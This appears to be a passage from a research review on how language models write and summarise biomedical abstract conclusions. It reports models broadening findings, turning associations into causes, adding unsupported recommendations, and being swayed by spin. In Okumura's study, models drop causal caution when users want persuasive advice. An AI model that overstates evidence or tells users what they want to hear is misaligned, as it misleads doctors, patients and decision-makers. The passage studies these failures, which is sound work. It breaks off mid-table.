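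The result is still informative, since the models could have written much the same paragraph whichever instruction they were given. Their output evidently reflects the style of conclusions, which usually contain few figures. Li and colleagues' central claim, that conclusion writing is "behaviorally distinct" from summary writing in their benchmark, is no broader than this. Their caution that the scores measure only agreement with the authors also applies to the gap.

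An accurate conclusion can score low on numeric consistency, so the large fall in that score does not necessarily mean that accuracy fell. For the sauce experiment, GPT-5.4 wrote that heating at 105°C for 60 seconds eradicated the spores, as the abstract reports. The authors wrote only that the method has "great potential" for sterilising liquid food, and the one number in their conclusion was for the heater's five electrodes. The judge gave the model's text 12 out of 100 for numeric consistency. GPT-5.4's conclusion about walnuts scored 100, and neither that text nor the authors' conclusion contained any numbers.

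Summaries tend to include figures and published conclusions often leave them out, so summaries must be marked down more often for adding figures. If adding figures lowered a text's score by 88 points, as it did in the sauce example, GPT-5.4's 22-point fall would require only an extra one in four summaries to contain figures missing from the published conclusion. The real penalties surely vary, but the calculation shows that the score could fall this far without any wrong numbers. Limiting length raised the numeric consistency of summaries by 8 points for GPT-5.4 and 20 for Gemini, which also fits this explanation because shorter texts have less room for figures.

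Some of the summaries may still have contained wrong figures. The judge would have caught a figure that contradicted the published conclusion, but not one that the conclusion didn't mention. Finding those errors would require comparing each summary with its abstract.

A published conclusion can also omit something a good summary should include. In *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*, Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-o1 whether each of 250 cancer trials had met its primary end point, the main outcome the researchers had chosen in advance. In ten trials, the model wrongly answered yes when given only the conclusion and correctly answered no when given the whole abstract. Six of those ten conclusions did not mention the primary end point. A summary that reported the failure would have been more useful to a reader, but it would have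 agreed less with the published conclusion.

Such cases are too rare to explain the average gap. Koechli and colleagues also examined ten randomly chosen failed trials that GPT-o1 had classified correctly, and only one had a conclusion that omitted the primary result for the whole group of patients. The failed trials that the model misclassified are a small minority, and they come from cancer research in seven major journals, so the rate could be higher or lower elsewhere.

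The gap also comes from a single judge's scores. Li and colleagues rescored some of the models' conclusions with a second judge, and the scores shifted considerably, but they report no second scores for the summaries. A different judge might penalise extra figures more or less heavily. With 30,000 abstracts, random variation should matter much less than how the judge scores.

### Inference, selection or style

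On average, summaries with no length limit captured almost all of the published conclusions' meaning that the models' conclusions captured. If drawing a conclusion usually required a large inference, these summaries should have missed part of that meaning. This result is the study's best evidence that writing a conclusion is mostly summarising.

It is not decisive, because a general score for meaning may be too coarse to reflect an inference. In the preeclampsia study, much of the interpretation was in the word "specificity". A summary that left out that word and reported higher levels in women with preeclampsia would still share most of the conclusion's meaning, so a judge might take off only a few points. The models may also have added interpretation to their summaries without being asked, since they often end a paragraph by explaining why a finding matters.

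Two of GPT-5.4's conclusions show how much the need for inference varies. One abstract describes four patients with thyroid eye disease whose tear glands had swollen unevenly. The results report only that the patients had overactive thyroids and that biopsies (small tissue samples) showed nothing specific. The authors concluded that uneven swelling can be part of the disease and that doctors may need a biopsy to rule out other causes. GPT-5.4 reached both conclusions and scored 88 for meaning. It could draw on the abstract's opening, which describes swollen tear glands as a possible feature of the disease, and on the methods, which explain that the doctors took biopsies to exclude other diagnoses. But it still had to combine these statements with the results.

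The other abstract is from a study of urinary incontinence in 237 women with type 2 diabetes. Incontinence was associated with older age, a higher body mass index and a history of vaginal delivery. The authors singled out body mass index as the modifiable factor. The abstract doesn't call it modifiable, but a reader can infer this because nobody can change their age or a past delivery. GPT-5.4 listed all three factors, repeated the links with poor sleep and recommended routine assessment. Its answer scored 62 for meaning. Apart from the recommendation, the answer was close to a summary, although the prompt had asked for a conclusion. The model may well have been able to infer which factor was modifiable, but its answer didn't make that the main point.

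Style can account for a surprising amount of the agreement between generated and published conclusions. Gao and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write conclusions from complete abstracts before and after training it on published conclusions. Training raised its word overlap with the authors' text from 30.8 to 35.5. BART, a model with only 400 million parameters, reached 34.2 after similar training, which was higher than GPT-3.5's score before training. Gao and colleagues suggest that training taught GPT-3.5 to use more typical scientific wording. Better reasoning could also have contributed, but BART is so small that it is unlikely to have beaten GPT-3.5 by reasoning better about medicine.

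Part of the numeric gap depends on how researchers phrase the request for a conclusion. *MedMeta* (2026), a test in which models write the conclusions of reviews that combine several studies, uses a different prompt from Li and colleagues'. It asks for the "single most important and specific takeaway message", including any numbers or effect sizes central to it, and rules out general summaries. This defines writing a conclusion mainly as selecting what to report. A model that followed the prompt well would often include figures, and Li and colleagues' judge would then mark it down wherever the authors had given none.

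Experts' summaries do not always simply restate a paper either. *Not too long do read* (Lyu and Ke, 2025) collects 35,626 short summaries that researchers wrote about papers in their reference lists. One of the papers concerns a stretch of cattle DNA that affects milk production, and its abstract ends with further evidence for where that stretch lies. The researcher who summarised it wrote instead that the paper shows how tracing shared ancestry can help locate such genes in farm animals. Here the researcher is judging what the paper contributes to the field, as one might expect in a conclusion.

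Lyu and Ke had five models summarise the same abstracts and traced the words in the summaries to the parts of the abstracts they came from. Researchers and models both drew most heavily on the results, but models reused more of the original wording. Between 33% and 40% of the words in the models' summaries did not appear in the abstract, compared with 46% in the researchers' summaries. If GPT-5.4 and Gemini do the same, their summaries would keep the phrasing and figures of the results section, which would help explain why style and numeric consistency fell so much while meaning hardly changed.

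Selection and style are therefore enough to explain the gap Li and colleagues found. Inference may account for some of the 4-to-6-point difference in meaning scores between the tasks when both have limits, but the scores don't show how much. Concluding and summarising can still differ in principle, but the comparison can't show whether models go beyond the stated results when asked for a conclusion.

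### Later data and newer models

Chang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *A PubMed-Scale Dataset of Structured Biomedical Abstracts*, have since built a larger collection, with 23.3 million abstracts. About 6 million have headings from their authors. GPT-4.1-mini divided the other 17.3 million into sections by copying their sentences under the right headings. This would let researchers repeat the comparison on papers whose authors never had to write a separate conclusion. Chang and colleagues do not test any model at writing conclusions.

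Their automatic headings would need some checking first. On abstracts whose real headings were known, GPT-4.1-mini's conclusion sections had a word-overlap score of 0.94 out of 1 with the authors' sections. Most errors came from misplaced boundaries. If part of the conclusion ended up under "Results", a model could copy it and appear to have inferred it.

Nobody appears to have published scores on Li and colleagues' task for models released since their study. The closest ongoing test is Jung and colleagues' SciConBench, which evaluates recent models every month. But on SciConBench, models must search for evidence and answer questions from systematic reviews, so the scores can't show whether newer models have become better at drawing conclusions from a single abstract. The scores also don't compare conclusions with summaries.

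### An experiment that would separate them

A better experiment would count inferences directly. Before any model wrote anything, experts would split each published conclusion into separate claims and mark those the rest of the abstract already states, much as the table for the preeclampsia study does. A second group would then check which of the remaining claims a careful reader could infer from the abstract, and exclude those that depend on the full paper. The main score would be the share of these inferable claims that a model's text contains. Experts would also check any additional claims against the abstract, so that a model would not lose credit for a sound inference missing from the published conclusion.

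The comparison also needs a summary that looks like a conclusion. Researchers could ask a model to state the main finding in one or two sentences, in the style of a conclusion, without interpretation or numbers. They would also ask for an ordinary conclusion with the same limits on length and numbers. If the ordinary conclusions contained no more inferable claims than the restated findings, the advantage of the conclusion prompt would come from selecting the main finding and from style.

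Changing the evidence would provide a further test, but researchers would have to choose the changes carefully. If they reversed a result, so that a treatment raised a patient's iron level instead of lowering it, a good summary and a good conclusion would both reverse. This change could not separate the two tasks, but it would be a useful check that the models were reading the results. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) uses this kind of reversal, pairing claims about a trial that differ only in the direction of the effect. Trials that found no effect have no clear opposite, so researchers would have to leave them out of this check.

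A more revealing change would keep the results the same but alter the conclusion they support. If a trial assigned patients at random, the researchers could rewrite the methods to say that patients chose their own treatment. A summary would then need only a small correction to its description of the study. But a conclusion that the drug "reduces" deaths should now say only that patients who took it died less often, because those who chose it might have been healthier to begin with.

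Replacing a drug's name with an invented one could also help distinguish concluding from summarising. In Bastan and colleagues' example, concluding that dopamine was involved required knowing what the injected drug does. If the drug had an invented name, a model could still summarise the experiment but would no longer have grounds for the claim about dopamine.

| Change | Expected if the conclusion prompt leads models to infer | Expected if it changes only selection and style |
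|---|---|---|
| Ask for the main finding in the form of a conclusion, without interpretation | Ordinary conclusions contain more inferable claims | Both contain about the same number |
| Replace random assignment with patients' own choice, leaving the results unchanged | Conclusions become more cautious about cause | Conclusions keep the wording of the results |
| Replace a known drug with an invented name | Claims that depend on how the drug works disappear | Little changes apart from the name |

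Models will probably work from altered abstracts without objecting. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) replaced the name of a medical treatment with the word "toaster" and tracked how a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, represented the word internally. After about six mentions, the model consistently represented "toaster" as a real treatment. This helps the experiment, because a model that rejected the altered text would give no useful answer. But a model that accepts anything it reads may accept a causal claim just as readily, which is a reason to include changes that should weaken a conclusion.

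Researchers should also remove all the results from some abstracts, to see how much of a published conclusion a model can guess from the topic and methods. Removing only half the results would make the test harder to interpret. *Experiments or Outcomes?* (2026) asked models to judge whether scientific hypotheses were feasible and gave them varying amounts of evidence. With half the evidence, models sometimes did worse than with the hypothesis alone, apparently because they relied too heavily on the part they had.

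An experiment with 500 abstracts would be large enough. The margin of error on a simple percentage would be at most about four and a half points, and experts could check all the abstracts by hand. The abstracts should be newer than the models' training data, so that no model has memorised the published conclusions. The altered abstracts would also help to expose memorising, since a memorised conclusion would fit the original study but not the altered one.

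## Do models claim more than the evidence shows?

A conclusion overreaches when it claims more than its evidence supports. Language models do this, and most of those tested broaden or strengthen claims more often than they narrow or weaken them. But in the largest tests, the models were summarising or paraphrasing, so they could see the original wording. Nobody appears to have measured how often current models overreach when they write a study's conclusion themselves.

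### Five steps that can fail

Overreach is easier to recognise if one asks which step from the result to the conclusion lacks support:

- **From sample to population.** A result about the people in a study becomes a statement about everyone like them. This requires that the participants resemble the others in whatever affects the result.
- **From association to cause.** Two things that occur together become cause and effect. This requires random assignment or some other good reason to exclude rival explanations.
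- **From short term to long term.** An effect over weeks becomes an effect over years, which requires evidence covering the longer period.
- **From a non-significant result to no effect.** A failure to detect a difference becomes proof that there is none. This requires a confidence interval narrow enough to exclude any difference that would matter.
- **From finding to recommendation.** A fact about patients becomes advice to doctors, which requires evidence that following the advice would do more good than harm.

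One sentence can fail at several of these steps. A writer can also overstate certainty at any of them, for example by changing "may" to "is".

### GPT-5.4's conclusions beside the evidence

Li and colleagues print ten of GPT-5.4's conclusions next to the abstracts, five from subject categories where the model scored well and five from categories where it scored badly. Ten examples can illustrate overreach, but they are too few to show how common it is. The four in this table are among the clearer cases.

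| Evidence in the abstract | Authors' conclusion | GPT-5.4's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Air pollution and blood pressure in 88 outdoor workers, measured weekly for four weeks | Exposure "is associated with elevated blood pressure in hypertensive and/or diabetic workers" | The results support the idea that long-term exposure to fine particles "contributes to elevated blood pressure" |
| 1,915 cardiac arrest patients; no significant difference in survival between weight groups, but better neurological outcomes in overweight patients | Body mass index "may have no direct influence on six-month survival", and moderately heavy patients may have a better neurological prognosis | The results suggest that "excess body weight does not adversely affect prognosis after cardiac arrest" |
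| A cross-sectional survey of 237 women with type 2 diabetes; incontinence went with poorer sleep | One risk factor, body mass index, is modifiable; severity of incontinence is associated with sleep quality | The findings highlight "the importance of routine assessment and management of UI and sleep problems" (UI is urinary incontinence) |
| 37 patients with Lewy body dementia; those who misidentified more objects also differed in how well they recognised textures | Misidentification "could be associated with impaired visual texture recognition" | Altered processing of viewpoint and texture are "important mechanisms underlying visual recognition disturbances" |

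GPT-5.4's conclusion for the pollution study presents four weeks of measurements as support for an effect of long-term exposure. The idea may have come from the abstract's background, which describes studies of long-term effects as sparse and controversial. If each worker's exposure had been about the same for years, the differences between workers might reflect long-term effects, but the abstract gives no exposure history. The verb "contributes" also presents an association as causal. Earlier, the same conclusion more carefully limits the association to "this cohort of outdoor workers".

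The cardiac arrest conclusion rests partly on a non-significant result. Survival was slightly higher in the heavier groups, but the abstract gives no confidence interval that would exclude harm. It also reports no neurological result for obese patients, although "excess body weight" includes them. The study covered only patients whose hearts had restarted, and the doctors mention that body mass index may affect the quality of resuscitation. If it does, some of the patients most harmed by excess weight would have died before they could enter the study. The doctors' own conclusion shares this last weakness, but they qualified it with "may".

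The survey recorded the women's incontinence, sleep and quality of life but didn't test any treatment, so it can't show that finding and treating incontinence would improve their lives. GPT-5.4 nevertheless wrote that routine assessment for incontinence would "improve overall well-being". Such assessment might still be sensible advice, and doctors could have other grounds for giving it. GPT-5.4 also wrote that incontinence "is common among women with type 2 diabetes". In the survey, 115 of the 237 women had it, but the abstract doesn't describe how the researchers recruited them, so the rate among other women with diabetes could be quite different.

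The dementia abstract supports one causal claim but not another. The researchers showed patients objects from usual and unusual angles, with clear and blurred textures. Because they controlled the angle and texture, they could test whether these affect recognition. But the link between patients' mistakes and their texture recognition scores is only a correlation, and more advanced disease could explain both. GPT-5.4 called this link a mechanism. The researchers wrote that the two "could be associated", which is more cautious than necessary because they had measured the correlation.

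GPT-5.4 was also sometimes more cautious than the authors. Its conclusion on the walnut review was that walnuts had "no significant effect" on blood sugar, while the authors wrote that walnuts do not improve it, a stronger claim that their narrow confidence interval supported. But the model also suggested that walnuts may help to manage obesity. The abstract reports no effect on weight, only a rise in two hormones. GPT-5.4 called that rise favourable, although people with obesity usually already have high levels of one of these hormones, leptin.

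Seven of the ten conclusions contain a sentence beginning "These findings", and much of the overreach is in those sentences. The text before them mostly restates the results, sometimes with tighter limits than the authors gave. GPT-5.4 writes longer conclusions than authors do, which leaves room for an extra sentence on why the finding matters. A strict word limit might therefore reduce overreach, though Li and colleagues did not score any outputs for overreach. Their instructions banned unsupported claims, but this did not prevent the examples in the table.

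### How often authors overreach

Models learn to write conclusions partly from published papers, so it helps to know how often authors take the same steps.

*Causal Language in Observational Studies* (2025) looked for claims of cause, rather than association, in the conclusions of 81,132 structured abstracts. The researchers trained a small language model to sort sentences by the strength of their claims, and found a causal claim in 31.0% of the conclusions. Causal claims include those with verbs such as "increase" and phrases such as "effective in" and "contribute to", so GPT-5.4's sentence on air pollution would probably count as one. Claims softened by "may" or "might" are counted separately.

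Some of these claims may be right, because a well-designed observational study can sometimes support a causal conclusion. The count also includes any conclusion with at least one causal sentence, so a model that writes longer conclusions than the authors has more chances to be counted. Researchers could run the same classifier on model-written conclusions of observational studies and compare the rate with the authors' own, adjusting for length to make the comparison fair, but no one seems to have done so.

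Authors also often misstate non-significant results. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) cites an analysis of 137 negative statements in abstracts. In 23% of them, the authors inferred from a non-significant result that the effect was absent in the population. In another 48%, they said there was no difference in the sample. They correctly reported that the result was not significant in only 18%. *Abandon Statistical Significance* (2017) attributes such errors to the significance threshold, because sorting results into significant and non-significant encourages researchers to treat the first group as proof of a difference and the second as proof of none.

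A model that imitated authors perfectly would therefore overreach quite often. Published abstracts may also be becoming less cautious. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that the frequency of words such as "may", "suggest" and "likely" in machine-learning abstracts fell by 22.8% after language models came into use, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words. The drop is consistent with authors letting models edit out cautious wording, but other changes in the field could have caused it, and medical abstracts may not have followed the same trend.

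### Broader claims in summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee ran the largest study of overreach by models so far. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, 4,300 of abstracts and 600 of full medical articles. The newest of these models date from early 2025, and later ones have superseded all ten, so the results are better evidence of a tendency to overreach than of how any current model behaves.

Coders looked for three kinds of generalisation. The first was generic statements, which describe a whole category without a word such as "some" or "most", as in "parental warmth is protective". The second was results stated in the present tense, which suggests that they hold beyond the people studied. The third was recommendations. Peters and Chin-Yee counted an overgeneralisation if a summary contained any of these and its source did not.

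One of their examples comes from a trial of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug. The trial's published conclusion was that either of two weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo through 26 weeks in young people, whether or not they were also taking metformin or basal insulin. LLaMA 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with type 2 diabetes. The model left out the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks, and added the word "safe".

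The table shows how often the models' summaries of 100 medical abstracts contained a generalised conclusion. All the models received a simple request for a summary, and some also received one that told them not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Text | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | |
| Claude 2 | 19% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
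| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | Not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51% | Not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Models differ widely. After a simple request, ChatGPT-4o broadened 48 of the 100 abstracts and narrowed 3. Claude 2 showed no clear tendency to broaden, with 10 broadened and 13 narrowed in a set of 200 abstracts. Peters and Chin-Yee found that newer models generally did worse. They suggest that training may be responsible, because developers train models on people's ratings, and people may prefer confident, widely applicable answers to hedged ones. The study did not test this explanation.

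Experts had already summarised the 100 full articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors, so Peters and Chin-Yee could compare the models with people. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70). This doesn't mean that models generalised 4.85 times as often, because odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. When an outcome is common, a ratio of odds is much larger than a ratio of percentages. For example, LLaMA 3.3 had an odds ratio of 39 against the original abstracts, but its 89% in the table is only about four and a half times their 20%.

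The figure of 4.85 also pools three models with very different odds ratios, which were about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo when researchers accessed it directly, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. The experts did not generalise significantly more than the articles did, but they were specialists writing for other specialists, and a university press office might have generalised more.

Asking models to be accurate raised the odds of a generalised conclusion by a factor of 1.9 (interval 1.11 to 3.26). Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only exception. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that the effect is similar to people thinking of something more after being told not to think of it. The odds were 76% lower when the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is, was 0 rather than 0.7.

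### What departure from the source measures

Peters and Chin-Yee took each source as their standard and did not assess whether a broader claim was justified. This matters because the sources differed widely in how often they generalised. Of the 200 original abstracts, 108 contained a generalised conclusion. These included 20 of the 100 medical abstracts and, by subtraction, 88 of the 100 from general science journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. The gap is more likely to exist because leading medical journals prefer the past tense than because so many more of the general science authors overstated their findings.

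Some of the changes they counted are therefore slight. One abstract on adults with obesity reported that bariatric surgery "was associated" with a lower incidence of some cancers, and DeepSeek wrote "is associated". Few readers would interpret the two sentences differently. But the scheme can understate a serious change. In a study of women with a history of diabetes in pregnancy, each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes later. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk". Peters and Chin-Yee list this as a change of tense, although the more important change is from association to cause.

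Recommendations were rare in these summaries. After a simple request, the four older models added a recommendation to 19 of 800 summaries and dropped one from 30. The task may explain the contrast with GPT-5.4's advice on incontinence, since advice fits naturally in a conclusion. A difference between older and newer models could also explain it, and one example doesn't show that GPT-5.4 often gives unsupported advice.

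The abstracts and articles given to the models in this study included the authors' conclusions, so the overreach it found was in summarising. Overreach could well be more common when a model has to write the conclusion itself, because it has no cautious wording from the authors to copy and must work out how far the result extends. It could also be less common, because the model has no overstated claim to repeat, and results sections usually report what happened to particular people, in the past tense and with numbers. A direct test would give the same model the same abstracts with and without their conclusions and have experts check both outputs against the results.

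### Tests of newer models

In June 2026, two studies tested newer models for related faults. One of them, *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026), examined certainty by having five models rewrite 397 sentences reporting scientific findings, as a paraphrase or as a *New York Times* report. The models also rewrote 800 sentences from radiology reports, as a paraphrase or in plain language for patients. The five were mostly small or inexpensive models, such as GPT-5.4-nano and Claude Haiku 4.5, rather than the leading ones of the time.

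Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty of a sentence as to lower it. In one case, a radiologist listed chronic lung disease as a possible explanation for a feature on an X-ray, and Qwen3, a small open model, stated it as the cause. Even when they only paraphrased a scientific finding, the models raised or lowered its certainty in 37.5% to 64% of cases. For two of them, the rate rose to about 75% when they wrote in the style of a news report.

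The models were paraphrasing single sentences, so they had little need to drop a hedge to save space. This suggests that overstatement isn't only a side effect of shortening. Repeated paraphrasing made overstatement more common in the medical sentences. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of them after one paraphrase and 40% after five, which matters if a text passes through several models before anyone reads it.

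Certainty is hard to measure, however. A model judge, GPT-5.4-mini, compared each pair of sentences without being told which was the original. Belem and colleagues checked its judgments against those of 129 people and found that they matched the group's average better than a typical person's did. But the people agreed only weakly with one another, so the direction of the overall result is more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

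Their results on remedies contradict those of Peters and Chin-Yee. The models distorted certainty more at a temperature of 0, where they always choose the most probable next word. Instructions to preserve certainty reduced the problem but didn't remove it. The two studies tested different models and measured different things, and a sentence can become more certain without covering more people. A low temperature may therefore narrow a claim's scope while making it sound surer. Until someone measures scope and certainty in the same texts, neither setting the temperature to 0 nor asking for accuracy is a dependable fix.

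The other study, Okumura's *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), is the closest available test of causal overclaiming by recent models, though it is about business, not medicine. It used six scenarios in which companies that used AI did better in some way, without good evidence that AI was the reason. In one, labour costs were 15% lower at firms that had adopted AI, but those firms also differed in size and industry. Four models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) answered each scenario ten times under two kinds of request. One asked them to examine the data academically from the perspective of causal relationships, and the other asked for advice that a user could present at a management meeting.

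Okumura counted an answer as cautious if it named a specific problem with the causal claim, such as a third factor or reversed cause and effect. For each model, 92% to 100% of answers to the academic request were cautious, but only 7% to 18% of answers to the request for advice were. Almost all the cautious advice came from a single scenario, in which the user asked how to judge the evidence. In the other five, where users wanted a plan or a way to explain the benefits, 1 answer in 200 was cautious.

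Okumura then asked the models to reconsider their advice "from the perspective of causal relationships". Between 71% and 100% of the answers that had lacked caution became cautious, depending on the model. An answer counted as cautious only if it named the problems, so the models could evidently identify them and were not merely agreeing with the user. But both the academic request and the follow-up told the models to think about causation. The study therefore compares answers given with a strong hint to answers given with an incentive to ignore the issue. Claude Opus 4.7 also scored all the answers, including its own, and Okumura checked only 50 answers by hand, all written by Claude Opus 4.7.

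Li and colleagues' instructions for writing a conclusion fall somewhere between these two requests. They forbid unsupported claims but do not mention causation, and they call for the kind of text in which authors often explain why a finding matters. If Okumura's result carries over to medicine, a model might describe a study's weaknesses correctly when asked and still leave them out of its conclusion. An overreaching conclusion would then be weak evidence that the model had misunderstood the study.

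Smaller tests on non-significant results suggest the same thing. *ReviewerGPT?* (2023) described an experiment with two abstracts about whether coffee makes people walk faster. Both reported the same results (p = 0.35), but one concluded that there was no evidence of an effect, and the other that the researchers had "definitely proved" there was none. The model preferred the first. This was an easy test, because few authors would write the second version.

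Newer models still make less obvious mistakes of this kind. In *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering*, GPT-5 sometimes confused a confirmed lack of benefit with a lack of evidence. One case involved a trial that found no significant differences between cemented and uncemented shoulder implants. GPT-5 also answered "yes" when asked whether an operation on the shoulder blade helps people with muscular dystrophy, where the reference answer was "no evidence", even though it acknowledged that no randomised trials existed.

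Models can also make the opposite error and find an effect in results that do not show one. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) describes an AI agent, a model that runs its own analyses, that seemed to read high p-values as high significance. In another analysis, the agent compared tooth loss in humans with tooth loss in chimpanzees, baboons and orangutans. None of the three differences was significant, and chimpanzees had lost more teeth than humans. The agent still concluded that humans "tend to have" more tooth loss, adding that "some comparisons" lacked strong support. These are single cases, so it isn't clear whether models more often misread a non-significant result as proof of no effect or as a real effect.

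### When a broad claim is justified

Models may broaden findings partly because of how they assess broad statements. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 18 conclusions from psychology and medicine to 192 laypeople, 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, and two models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Each conclusion had a generic version ("statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events"), a past-tense version and a hedged version. Participants used five-point scales to rate how widely the conclusion applied, how credible it was and how likely they were to use or share it.

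Psychologists and biomedical researchers rated the generic statements lower than laypeople did, and the models rated them higher. When rating how widely a statement applied, biomedical researchers scored it about half a point lower than laypeople did, ChatGPT-5 a quarter of a point higher and DeepSeek half a point higher. The gap was larger for credibility, which ChatGPT-5 rated a full point higher than laypeople did. Putting a conclusion in the past tense narrowed experts' reading of it more than laypeople's, but had less effect on the models.

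Peters and colleagues also asked which wording best reports a significant finding with a medium-sized effect. Only 6% of people chose the generic statement, while 64% chose "this study suggests". ChatGPT-5 chose the generic statement 52% of the time, often with the explanation that it sounded confident and was easy for non-experts to use. DeepSeek mostly chose "this study suggests", as people did, even though it had rated generic statements as widely applicable. A model's ratings may not reliably predict what it will write.

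High ratings are not necessarily mistakes, either. Many large trials support the claim about statins, and DeepSeek often defended its ratings by citing related research. Peters and colleagues accept that such ratings can be warranted, since a model has access to more of the literature than most people do. But they argue that published research leans towards positive findings, and that a well-supported generic statement can still hide differences between patients.

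Broad conclusions can also be defended more generally, because researchers run trials to learn how to treat people who were not in them. A conclusion limited to the participants would be of little use to a doctor. Peters and Chin-Yee agree that generalising is essential to science when the evidence supports it. But they object to the models' summaries because someone who asks for a summary wants the authors' claim, and a broader claim is unfaithful even if it is true.

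That objection doesn't apply to conclusion writing, where the model has to decide how far the result extends. A large trial with varied participants may justify a broad conclusion, and a narrow one could be too cautious. Experts would have to judge each claim against the study's design, sample and precision rather than the authors' wording. Prior knowledge is a weaker justification for broad claims here than it was for the ratings, because the instructions limit the model to the abstract. Statins do prevent heart attacks, but concluding that from a four-week study that measured only cholesterol would still be overreach.

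## Do models judge the evidence or follow its wording?

A language model can reach the right conclusion about a trial in at least three ways. It can weigh the size of the effect, the confidence interval and the study's design. It can copy the authors' framing, meaning how they describe the results and which ones they stress. Or it can recall what studies of the treatment usually find. For most abstracts, all three lead to the same answer, so a correct conclusion is weak evidence of which one the model used.

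In the cancer trials that Koechli and colleagues studied, models could usually judge whether a trial had met its primary end point without seeing the results. GPT-o1 was right in 92% of cases when it had only the authors' conclusion, and in 97% when it had the whole abstract. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, was right in 90% of cases with the methods and conclusion, and adding the results did not improve its accuracy.

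Researchers can separate the explanations by changing one part of the material and keeping the rest constant:

| Explanations to separate | Change to the material | What would tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Weighing or copying | Reword the abstract but keep every result | The answer stays the same if the model weighs results and changes if it copies |
| Weighing or recalling | Replace the treatment's name with an invented word | The answer stays the same if the model weighs results; a model that recalls has nothing to go on |
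| Copying or recalling | Remove the numbers and describe a familiar treatment in words that contradict what is known about it | The answer fits the words if the model copies and fits earlier research if it recalls |

Rewording matters most in practice, because authors often describe disappointing results in favourable terms.

### How common spin is

*Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) uses a classification of spin with three main groups. Authors may report results misleadingly, for example by leaving out the outcome they had planned to measure and stressing another. They may report the results correctly but interpret them wrongly. They may also extend the results to patients they did not study, a form of overreach also found in models' output.

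Most counts of spin cover trials that did not show a significant effect on their main outcome, where authors have the most reason to use it. Ajdovec and colleagues cite manual checks that found spin in 47% to 71% of such trials' abstracts, depending on the field. In *Spin in the Titles and Abstracts*, Hamdan, Niewchas and colleagues (2025) found it in 35 of 66 abstracts (53%) from allergy and immunology. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* found it in 25 of 71 trials (35%). The most common form in the myeloma trials was optimistic language, such as calling a non-significant result "encouraging", followed by emphasis on a secondary outcome.

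The rates depend partly on who is judging, because there is no sharp line between spin and fair emphasis. *Characterizing Spin in Psychiatric Clinical Research Literature Using Large Language Models* used a language model as the judge, and it found possible or probable spin in 44.6% of 663 abstracts of trials and meta-analyses. When tested on 60 abstracts with known labels, the model caught every case of spin but flagged 9% of the clean abstracts. If it made errors at the same rates on the 663, the true figure would be about 39%.

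### The spin experiment

Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Web of Words*, tested whether spin, or wording that overstates a treatment's benefit, affects how models read a trial. They used 30 pairs of abstracts that Boutron and colleagues had prepared for a 2014 study of cancer doctors and researchers. The first abstract in each pair contained spin and came from a cancer trial of at least 100 patients that had found no significant effect on any primary outcome. Boutron and colleagues made the second by rewriting the first without the spin, keeping its length within 25 words of the original. They also replaced the treatments' names with labels such as "treatment A", which made it harder for doctors and models to rely on what they knew about a drug.

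Yun and colleagues gave the abstracts to 22 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, several versions of Llama and seven biomedical models. Each model had three tasks.

In the first task, models read a short definition of spin and then said whether an abstract contained it. Their average accuracy was 67%, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 97% and GPT-4o Mini 85%, while some models gave the same answer for every abstract. Biomedical training didn't help. The specialised models averaged 63%, about the same as general models with openly available weights.

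For the second task, the models answered five questions on a scale from 0 to 10, including whether treatment A would be beneficial to patients. These instructions did not mention spin. Yun and colleagues fitted a simple regression for each model:

score = β₀ + β₁ × (1 if the abstract contains spin, 0 if not)

With only one yes-or-no variable, β₁ is the model's average score for the abstracts with spin minus its average for the rewritten ones. The experts in the 2014 study rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial when the abstract contained spin. The average difference for the models was 3.38 points, and every model's difference was larger than the experts'. The smallest, 1.24, came from BioMedGPT 7B, a small model that sometimes failed to give a valid score.

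Being able to detect spin did little to stop a model from being swayed by it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified spin almost perfectly and still rated the treatment 2.5 points higher when the abstract contained it. The experts also rated treatments as more beneficial when there was spin but, unlike the model, they rated those trials as slightly less rigorous and less important than the same trials without it. They may have sensed that something was wrong and partly corrected for it.

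### What changes in the breast cancer abstract

The size of the models' shift is hard to interpret without knowing what Boutron and colleagues changed. Yun and colleagues print one pair in full, from a 400-patient trial comparing the drugs fulvestrant (treatment A) and anastrozole (comparator B) for advanced breast cancer. The primary outcome was the time until the disease progressed.

| | Abstract with spin | Rewritten abstract |
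|---|---|---|
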